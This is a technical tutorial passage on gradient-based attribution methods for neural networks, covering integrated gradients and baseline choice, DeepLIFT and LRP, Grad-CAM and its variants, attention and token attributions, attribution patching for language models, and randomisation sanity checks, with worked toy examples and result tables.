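For the toy function, suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 1). Along the line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2. The function's slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in $x_1$, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is 0.5 throughout and $x_2$ changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1.5, the difference between the function's outputs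 at the input and the baseline.

This agreement is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$, on the left and the sum of all the attributions on the right. In the toy example, $g'$ is 2.5 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, so its average is 1.5. The result holds despite the kinks of a ReLU, because the function has no jumps like the one in the income tree.

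The formula contains an integral, which software replaces with an average over $m$ points on the line:

$$a_i \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The cost is $m$ forward and backward passes, which a computer can run in batches. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. They recommend running the model on the input and the baseline, comparing the difference with the sum of the attributions, and adding steps if the two disagree. For the toy function, where the total should be 1.5, the check gives:

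| Steps | Attribution of $x_1$ | Sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.993 | 1.493 | 0.4% |

With a single step and a baseline of zero, the method is the same as gradient times input. Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint of each interval instead of at its end is often more accurate. Here it gives exactly 1 for $x_1$ with 10 steps.

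A correct sum doesn't guarantee that each attribution is correct, because an overestimate for one pixel can cancel an underestimate for another. A stricter test is to double the number of steps and see whether the map changes.

### Choosing a baseline

With the baseline (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the toy function's attributions at (2, 1) become (0, 0.5). The attribution to $x_1$ is 0 because increasing it from 1 to 2 doesn't change the output. The attributions again sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which is now 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they explain the output of 1.5 relative to different baseline outputs, 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

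In Sarpong and Commey's example of the interaction $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) splits the output evenly between the two features, while the baseline (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$. They also cite a comparison in which using an all-zero baseline and using an average input gave opposite signs for most features. A map from integrated gradients therefore can't be interpreted without its baseline.

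Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings of all zeros. A near-zero score isn't enough on its own, because a photograph of a microscope with tiny changes designed to fool the network may have a score of zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. The near-zero test also suits probabilities better than logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning.

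A black baseline has the same weakness as gradient times input. Black pixels in the photograph don't differ from the baseline, so they get zero attribution, and a black ball doesn't appear in the map. A black baseline is still adequate when nothing dark matters to the question, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images is too strong as a general rule. They prefer a blurred copy or an average image, but blurring barely changes large areas of even colour, so these get little attribution. Users should also check what zero means in their software. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour, an array of zeros is a uniform or blurry average image, and a black image has negative values.

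Another method, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines, such as randomly chosen training images, to avoid relying on a single one. For the toy function, averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). These attributions sum to 1, which is the output of 1.5 minus the baselines' average output of 0.5. The average is less arbitrary but harder to describe, because it doesn't compare the input with any particular alternative.

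A straight line from a black image passes through dim versions of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The gradients there affect the result just as much as those near the photograph. Other methods use different paths. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, while Guided Integrated Gradients adapts its path to the gradients along the way. By the same calculus, any smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same total, but it may divide that total differently among the pixels.

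### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients may need hundreds of backward passes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are designed to compute contributions in one pass by changing the factor that backpropagation uses at each non-linear function.

LRP starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each unit $i$ receives a share in proportion to what it added to the weighted sum of unit $j$ above it:

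$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{ji'}\,x_{i'} + b_j}\;r_j$$

The most common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The procedure repeats until it reaches the input. Ancona and colleagues showed that ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, except that backpropagation uses the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ in place of the slope of the non-linear function $\phi$ at $z$.

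DeepLIFT compares two forward passes, one with the input and one with a baseline. In its standard form, the Rescale rule, it replaces the slope with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. The last step multiplies the result by $x_i - x_i'$ rather than by $x_i$. In the toy function, the ReLU's input is −1 at (2, 1) and 1 at the baseline (0, 0):

| Method | Factor at the ReLU | Value at (2, 1) | Attributions |
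|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slope at $z$ | 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| ε-LRP | $\phi(z)/z$ | 0/(−1) = 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | $\big(\phi(z)-\phi(z')\big)/(z-z')$ | (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |

DeepLIFT finds the contribution of $x_1$ and agrees with integrated gradients. It also handles the threshold example correctly. With a baseline of 0, it assigns the feature a contribution of 0.1 at $x = 10.1$, whereas gradient times input assigns 10.1.

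For ReLU networks, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, because $\text{ReLU}(z)/z$, like the slope of ReLU, is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion by a different method. This result contradicts the common description of LRP as a cure for saturation, which appears in papers by Smilkov and colleagues and by Sundararajan and colleagues. LRP does not cure saturation on the toy function, where it assigns 0.5 of the 1.5 output to $x_2$ and the remaining 1 to the bias in the last layer, leaving nothing for $x_1$.

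Biases explain much of the disagreement between these methods. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales every activation equally and doesn't change which units are active. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from the input to zero, and averaging it along that line has no effect. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give the same attributions, and these are complete, meaning they add up to the output. These networks are an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions. FullGrad, another method in their survey, adds the biases' contributions to the map so that the total equals the output.

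The equivalence between ε-LRP and gradient times input can fail when the network uses a different non-linear function or a different LRP rule. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has a value of about 0.5 near $z = 0$, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrates its attributions on a few features and fails to produce meaningful maps. Practitioners also often combine several LRP rules in one network, for example using one that gives positive contributions extra weight in the upper layers. The resulting maps can differ from gradient times input even with ReLUs.

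DeepLIFT is close to integrated gradients because, at a single ReLU, its factor is exactly the average slope between baseline and input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes it as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Over several layers the two methods can give different results, because DeepLIFT multiplies the layers' average slopes together, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, their attributions correlated very highly on most tasks, so DeepLIFT was a good and much faster approximation.

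The exception was a recurrent network for text, which multiplies activations with each other. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. The output is 2 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the attributions should sum to 2. DeepLIFT applies the ordinary chain rule to the multiplication and assigns 2 to each feature, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients assigns 4/3 and 2/3, which gives the correct total. The attention layers of language models also multiply activations, so a user who applies DeepLIFT to them should check that the attributions sum to the change in output, or use rules designed for that architecture.

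### What the axioms require

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that had them all:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero.
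- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

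The raw gradient violates sensitivity (a) on the toy function with the baseline (0, 1) and the input (2, 1) because of saturation. Completeness rules out this failure because, when only one feature changes, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

Implementation invariance is the hardest to see from a map. Sundararajan and colleagues use two networks:

$$p = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

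The networks $p$ and $q$ have the same output for every input but differ internally. At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $p$ and (2, −1) for $q$. DeepLIFT's results differ because it applies the chain rule to finite differences, which makes the result depend on how the function is broken into steps. The ordinary chain rule doesn't have this problem. The result for LRP depends on whether biases take a share of the relevance. If they do, ε-LRP equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. If they don't, it gives the same two conflicting attributions as DeepLIFT.

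Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, from 2026, compares many methods by these axioms. The entries for the methods in this section are as follows, where "partly" means that the property depends on the network or on the version of the method:

| Method | Complete | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
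| Gradient times input | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 per copy |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 per step |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | 1 |
| LRP | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | 1 |

Some entries need qualification. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad satisfy linearity only if they keep their signs. LRP is complete only if one counts the relevance that goes to biases, and DeepLIFT only if the network doesn't multiply activations. The Rescale rule is not implementation invariant, although a second table in the same survey lists it as such. The networks $p$ and $q$ are a counterexample. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise lists DeepLIFT and LRP as lacking this property and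 SmoothGrad as having it.

Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no other single path preserves symmetry. Shapley values, which average over one path for each order of adding the features, satisfy the same axioms, but the two methods can disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give half to each, because raising either number alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Their practical argument for integrated gradients is that it takes less computation, since even a single Shapley path for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000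 evaluations.

The axioms are more useful for ruling out bad methods than for showing that a method is good. A rule that attributes the entire difference in output to the top left pixel would satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and linearity without explaining anything. Sensitivity (b) excludes that rule, but the axioms don't establish whether a black image is a sensible baseline or whether dimmed photographs are a fair test of the network.

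## Explaining with gradients at internal layers

The backward pass computes the gradient of the output with respect to every hidden activation before it reaches the input, so one can stop it at a hidden layer and explain the output in terms of the units there. This produces coarse, clean heatmaps for image classifiers, and for language models it estimates how much each internal component affects an answer.

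A convolutional network applies many small filters at every position of an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to parts of objects, such as eyes or wheels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its units respond to such parts but still have a position in the image. The fully connected layers after it mix all the positions. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the last convolutional layer has only 196 positions (14 by 14) for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. Computing gradients only back to this layer also avoids much of the graininess of pixel-level maps.

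### Grad-CAM on two small feature maps

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight and adds up the weighted maps. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of positions. The weight is the average gradient of the class's logit over the map:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

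The ReLU sets positions with a negative total to zero, as these probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps locate objects less accurately without it. After this step, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

For a network with two feature maps of 2 by 2, the forward and backward passes might give these numbers:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
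|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activation | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradient | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Map 2, activation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Map 2, gradient | −2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The average gradient is 1 for the first map and −1 for the second. The weighted sum is the first map minus the second, which is 2, 3, −2 and 0. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so the heatmap is 2, 3, 0 and 0, and the top right is brightest.

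Averaging the gradients makes most sense in a network that already averages its feature maps. Standard ResNets and DenseNets, two common families of image classifiers, reduce each map to its mean and compute the logit as a weighted sum of the means. The gradient is then the same at every position of a map, so averaging it loses no information. Before the ReLU, each cell of the heatmap equals the amount that position adds to the logit, apart from the bias. Class activation mapping (CAM) already existed for such networks, and Grad-CAM extends it to other designs.

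Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the brightest region. With one guess per image, VGG-16 with Grad-CAM failed on 56.5 per cent of the images, compared with 61.1 per cent for raw gradient maps from the same network. The classifier had already got the class wrong in 30.4 per cent of the images. The researchers also compared the maps with the results of occlusion, and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model, but 0.254 is a weak correlation.

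### Resolution

A Grad-CAM heatmap has no more detail than the layer it comes from. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet has a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth outlines in published heatmaps come from interpolation.

Even the claim that a cell represents the pixels beneath it is an assumption. A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can respond to 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph. Mucsányi and colleagues call this assumption "a huge leap of trust" but accept it as roughly right because convolutional layers preserve location.

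Guided Grad-CAM is meant to recover the detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map was for. Participants answered correctly 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. But Grad-CAM adds only the coarse location, and the fine detail still has all the faults of guided backpropagation.

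### Keeping each position's own gradient

In the example above, the brightest cell of the heatmap is at the top right, where both gradients are zero, so a small change in either activation would not affect the logit. The cell is bright because the first map has a large activation there and its average gradient, which comes from other positions, is positive.

To avoid this, Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

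$$L_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed to give usable maps at early layers as well as late ones, does the same but sets negative gradients to zero. Some implementations of Grad-CAM keep the averaging but leave out negative gradients. The four versions disagree about the example:

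| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 2.5 | 5.25 | 2 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If a single fully connected layer without a bias computes the logit from these activations, the logit is 8, and each HiResCAM value is exactly what its position adds to that total. LayerCAM's value of 3 at the bottom left is too high because it leaves out the first map's contribution of −1 there.

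Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM has this property when applied to the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. The guarantee does not hold for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In a standard ResNet or DenseNet, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants without the averaging step for their experiments.

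On these variants, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds of object. But they overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8 against 29.1 per cent on the ResNet variant), and people judged them more focused on the object for most classes. A map that covers the object better can therefore be a worse explanation. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, although HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

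Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, had a different complaint, that small objects fade when an image contains several of the same kind. In their example, three feature maps with 80 positions each detect the object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The activation and the gradient are both 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the third map hardly shows. Grad-CAM++ instead adds up the positive gradients with a coefficient for each position, which in the usual software is

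$$c^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

This evens out the weights in the example to 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. But the gradients in real networks are much smaller. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) computed the coefficients for 10,000 images on VGG-16 and found nearly all of them close to 1/2. With equal coefficients, the weights in the example return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2. A few coefficients were extremely large in magnitude, below −1,000,000 in one case, because the denominator can come close to zero. They conclude that Grad-CAM++ gives practically the same maps as Grad-CAM with positive gradients, which is simpler and doesn't have this instability.

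Methods that keep the positions separate are better for small objects. *On Thin Ice* (2025) therefore uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM on aerial photographs, where the animals are often tiny and partly hidden.

The choice of variant can also change conclusions about a model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the heatmaps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed during fine-tuning. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.78 between those from before and after fine-tuning, compared with 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for InceptionV3.

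### Attention weights and their gradients

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, process a list of tokens, which for an image are small patches. Attention moves information between positions in the list. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and averages the values using these weights.

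The attention weights look like a ready-made saliency map, but they are the same whichever class one asks about. Gradient-weighted attention makes them specific to a class by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the class's logit. If $P_h$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ out of $H$, a common version is

$$E=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial P_h}\odot P_h\right)$$

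where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Attention weights are never negative, so this is the LayerCAM rule applied to attention instead of feature maps. Gradient attention rollout also combines the layers by multiplying their matrices, to follow information from the patches to the output. Grad-CAM works on transformers too, with the patches in place of grid cells.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared these methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The study removed patches in order of attribution and recorded the model's average confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is right. Confidence averaged 0.336 for both Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, 0.407 for the last layer's plain attention weights, 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this architecture, and averaging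 the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, worked better here. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all classes worsened its result to 0.475, so much of its lead came from using class-specific maps. The classifier was only 57 per cent accurate, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

### Relevance propagation through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers because they contain operations that don't preserve the total relevance. One is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the activations at each position to a standard mean and spread. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output unchanged, so by the chain rule, gradient times input adds up to zero across the operation, however much the network's output depends on it. The usual remedy is to treat the spread it divides by as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a linear operation.

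Multiplication causes the opposite problem, because gradient times input counts a product once for each factor. The half-rule halves these attributions, which restores the right total.

Attention multiplies attention weights by values, and relevance methods can handle this product in two ways. The simpler way is to treat the attention weights as constants and assign all the relevance to the values. This makes the operation linear but overlooks tokens that matter only because they change where the model attends. AttnLRP, a 2024 method, splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' share through the softmax to the queries and keys, so tokens that only redirect attention can also receive relevance.

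### Attributions for tokens

To explain an output in terms of the prompt, the backward pass normally has to go all the way to the embeddings, because by the higher layers attention has mixed information from other tokens into each position. For example, the activation at the position of "good" in "not good" may contain mostly the negation, so an attribution to that activation doesn't show much about the word "good" by itself.

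If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the gradient times input attribution is

$$a_t=e_t\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t}$$

An embedding of (2, −1) with a gradient of (0.5, 0.25) has an attribution of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the tokenizer has split a word into several tokens, their attributions can be added. The output to differentiate is often the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, such as "Spain" and "China". Integrated gradients and relevance propagation can also give an attribution per token.

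### Attribution patching

To find out how a language model produces an answer, researchers usually swap activations between prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use one prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second with Beijing instead. To test one component, such as an attention head or a single neuron, researchers run the model on the first prompt, overwrite the component's activation with its value from the second, and record how much less likely "Spain" becomes. This method, called activation patching, measures the effect directly, but it needs a separate run for each component at each position. GPT-2 Small (2019) has 144 attention heads, so a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Testing single neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs.

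Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $n(x)$ is a component's activation on the original prompt $x$, $n(x')$ its activation on the second prompt, and $m$ the output of interest, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial n}$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives the gradients for every component. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 2) on the original prompt and (3, 1) on the second, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The difference in activations is (2, −1), so swapping in the second activation should raise the output by 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. This estimate is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly to the swap. Otherwise, it can be too high or too low.

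Kramár and colleagues are mostly concerned with components that the estimate misses, because finding them would mean testing every component with real swaps. Researchers can discard false alarms by testing only a short list of promising components this way.

One common cause is saturated attention. When only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of the match between key and query. At a match of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If the swap lowers the match to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015, but the weight falls by 0.498, about 34 times as much. Computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model fixes this. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

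The second cause is cancellation, which happens when later layers counteract a component's direct effect on the output. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect through later layers is −9.5, the true total is 0.5. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 5 per cent, at −9.975, the estimated total is 0.025, and a component with a real effect almost disappears from the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that counteracts the component leaves the direct effect of 10.

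They call the method with both corrections AtP\*. On language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with far fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. To estimate how much the method still misses, they swap random groups of the remaining components and derive an upper limit on the largest effect among them. They tested how well the estimates rank the components, but not whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

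### Better gradients for patching

Integrated gradients can also correct the estimate. In the attention example, multiplying the average slope between a match of 6 and a match of 0 by the change of −6 gives the true fall of 0.498. For a single component, averaging the gradient along the line between its two activations always gives the exact effect of the swap. But this takes several passes for each component, and a real swap takes only one. Practical versions use fewer passes by moving many components along the line together, which makes the result approximate again.

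The same idea works for edges, which carry one component's output to a later component. The estimated effect of swapping an edge is the difference in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. With integrated gradients, this gradient is an average over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings. The edges with the largest estimates form a circuit, a small part of the network that may be enough to produce the behaviour.

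*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a factor from relevance propagation and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, applies the half-rule where a model multiplies activations in its gates, and uses the ratio of an activation function's output to its input instead of the slope. Most of the models in the paper use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU's ratio stays between 0 and 1, so it doesn't grow without bound near zero as the sigmoid's does. The method has no special rule for attention.

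To compare the estimates with real swaps, they used 100 prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The table shows the correlation (1 is perfect agreement) for four of their eight models. In each cell, the first number is for plain attribution patching and the second is for RelP. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds its output to, and the MLP layers are the fully connected layers between the attention layers.

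| Model | Residual stream | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP was closer to the real swaps in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models. Plain attribution patching looks much worse here than in Kramár and colleagues' tests, probably because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole layers. A larger swap moves the model further from the point at which the gradient was valid. Kramár and colleagues recommend real swaps for whole layers, since there are few enough layers to test. A high correlation doesn't mean that the sizes are right, because estimates that are all half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1.

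RelP also did about as well as integrated gradients with 10 steps at finding circuits for matching verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The circuits consisted of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret. About 100 such features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half of it.

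The results are less encouraging for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, though small by the standards of 2026. Neither method's estimates had a correlation above 0.62 with the real swaps. Because the comparison included only one model of that size, it isn't clear whether size or some other feature of Qwen2-7B explains the weaker results. On models this large or larger, the safest use of the estimates is to choose which components to test with real swaps.

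## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

It is easier to check whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned than to show that the map is right. The test is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, compute the map again and compare the two maps. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so if its map for a photograph of a bird looks the same as the trained network's, the map doesn't explain how the trained network recognises birds.

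Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one randomising the weights and the other the training labels. Researchers have since applied both tests to other kinds of model, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), but they disagree about what the results mean.

### Randomising the weights

In the weight test, the researcher replaces the weights in the top layer of a trained network, which computes the logits, with random numbers, then recomputes the maps and measures how similar they are to the originals. The researcher then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights are left. A variant randomizes only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

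Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a classifier for the photographs of ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They compared the maps by eye and with three measures:

- Rank correlation sorts the pixels by attribution and compares the two orders, either with the signs or with absolute values.
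- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
- The third measure correlates histograms of gradients, which here record the directions of edges in the map and have nothing to do with backpropagation.

The rank correlation between two maps can depend on whether the attributions keep their signs. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, 3, −2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, −3, 2 and −1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values, which are unchanged, but 0.2 for the signed values.

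The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed drastically once the top layer had random weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and for one with completely random weights.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. Even when every layer was randomized, the outline of the object remained visible, and a viewer would have called the map similar to the original. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed values fell to about zero. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs.

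Some of the maps published in the paper were wrong. A reviewer noticed that the maps for Guided Grad-CAM matched those for guided backpropagation pixel for pixel, even where Grad-CAM gave a region no weight. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both methods' maps from changing when the early layers did. Guided backpropagation fails even without this bug, since its map stayed the same when they randomised the last layer in their own test on VGG-16.

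### Shuffling the labels

In the label test, the researcher randomly assigns the training labels to the images and trains a new network on them. With no pattern to learn, the network has to memorise each image's label. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until they got more than 95 per cent of the training images right. The networks did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how a normal network connects images with labels should look different for a network that has only memorised the labels. Each method had the same result as in the weight test.

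Failing this test is weaker evidence than failing the weight test. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the features that help classify an image may also help memorise it. This is quite likely on MNIST, where the images differ only in their white strokes, so a network has to use the strokes for either task. A correct map could therefore highlight the strokes for both networks.

### What the input contributes to the map

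Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply a rate by the input or by its distance from a baseline, and this factor doesn't depend on the weights. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = w\cdot x$. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so integrated gradients gives

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\,w_i$$

With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the output rises by 6, so by completeness the attribution has to be 6. The paper by Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly prints half the correct value, which would give 3 here. If the weights are random, the map is the image multiplied by noise. On MNIST, where the background is black, the noise appears only on the digit, which stays readable.

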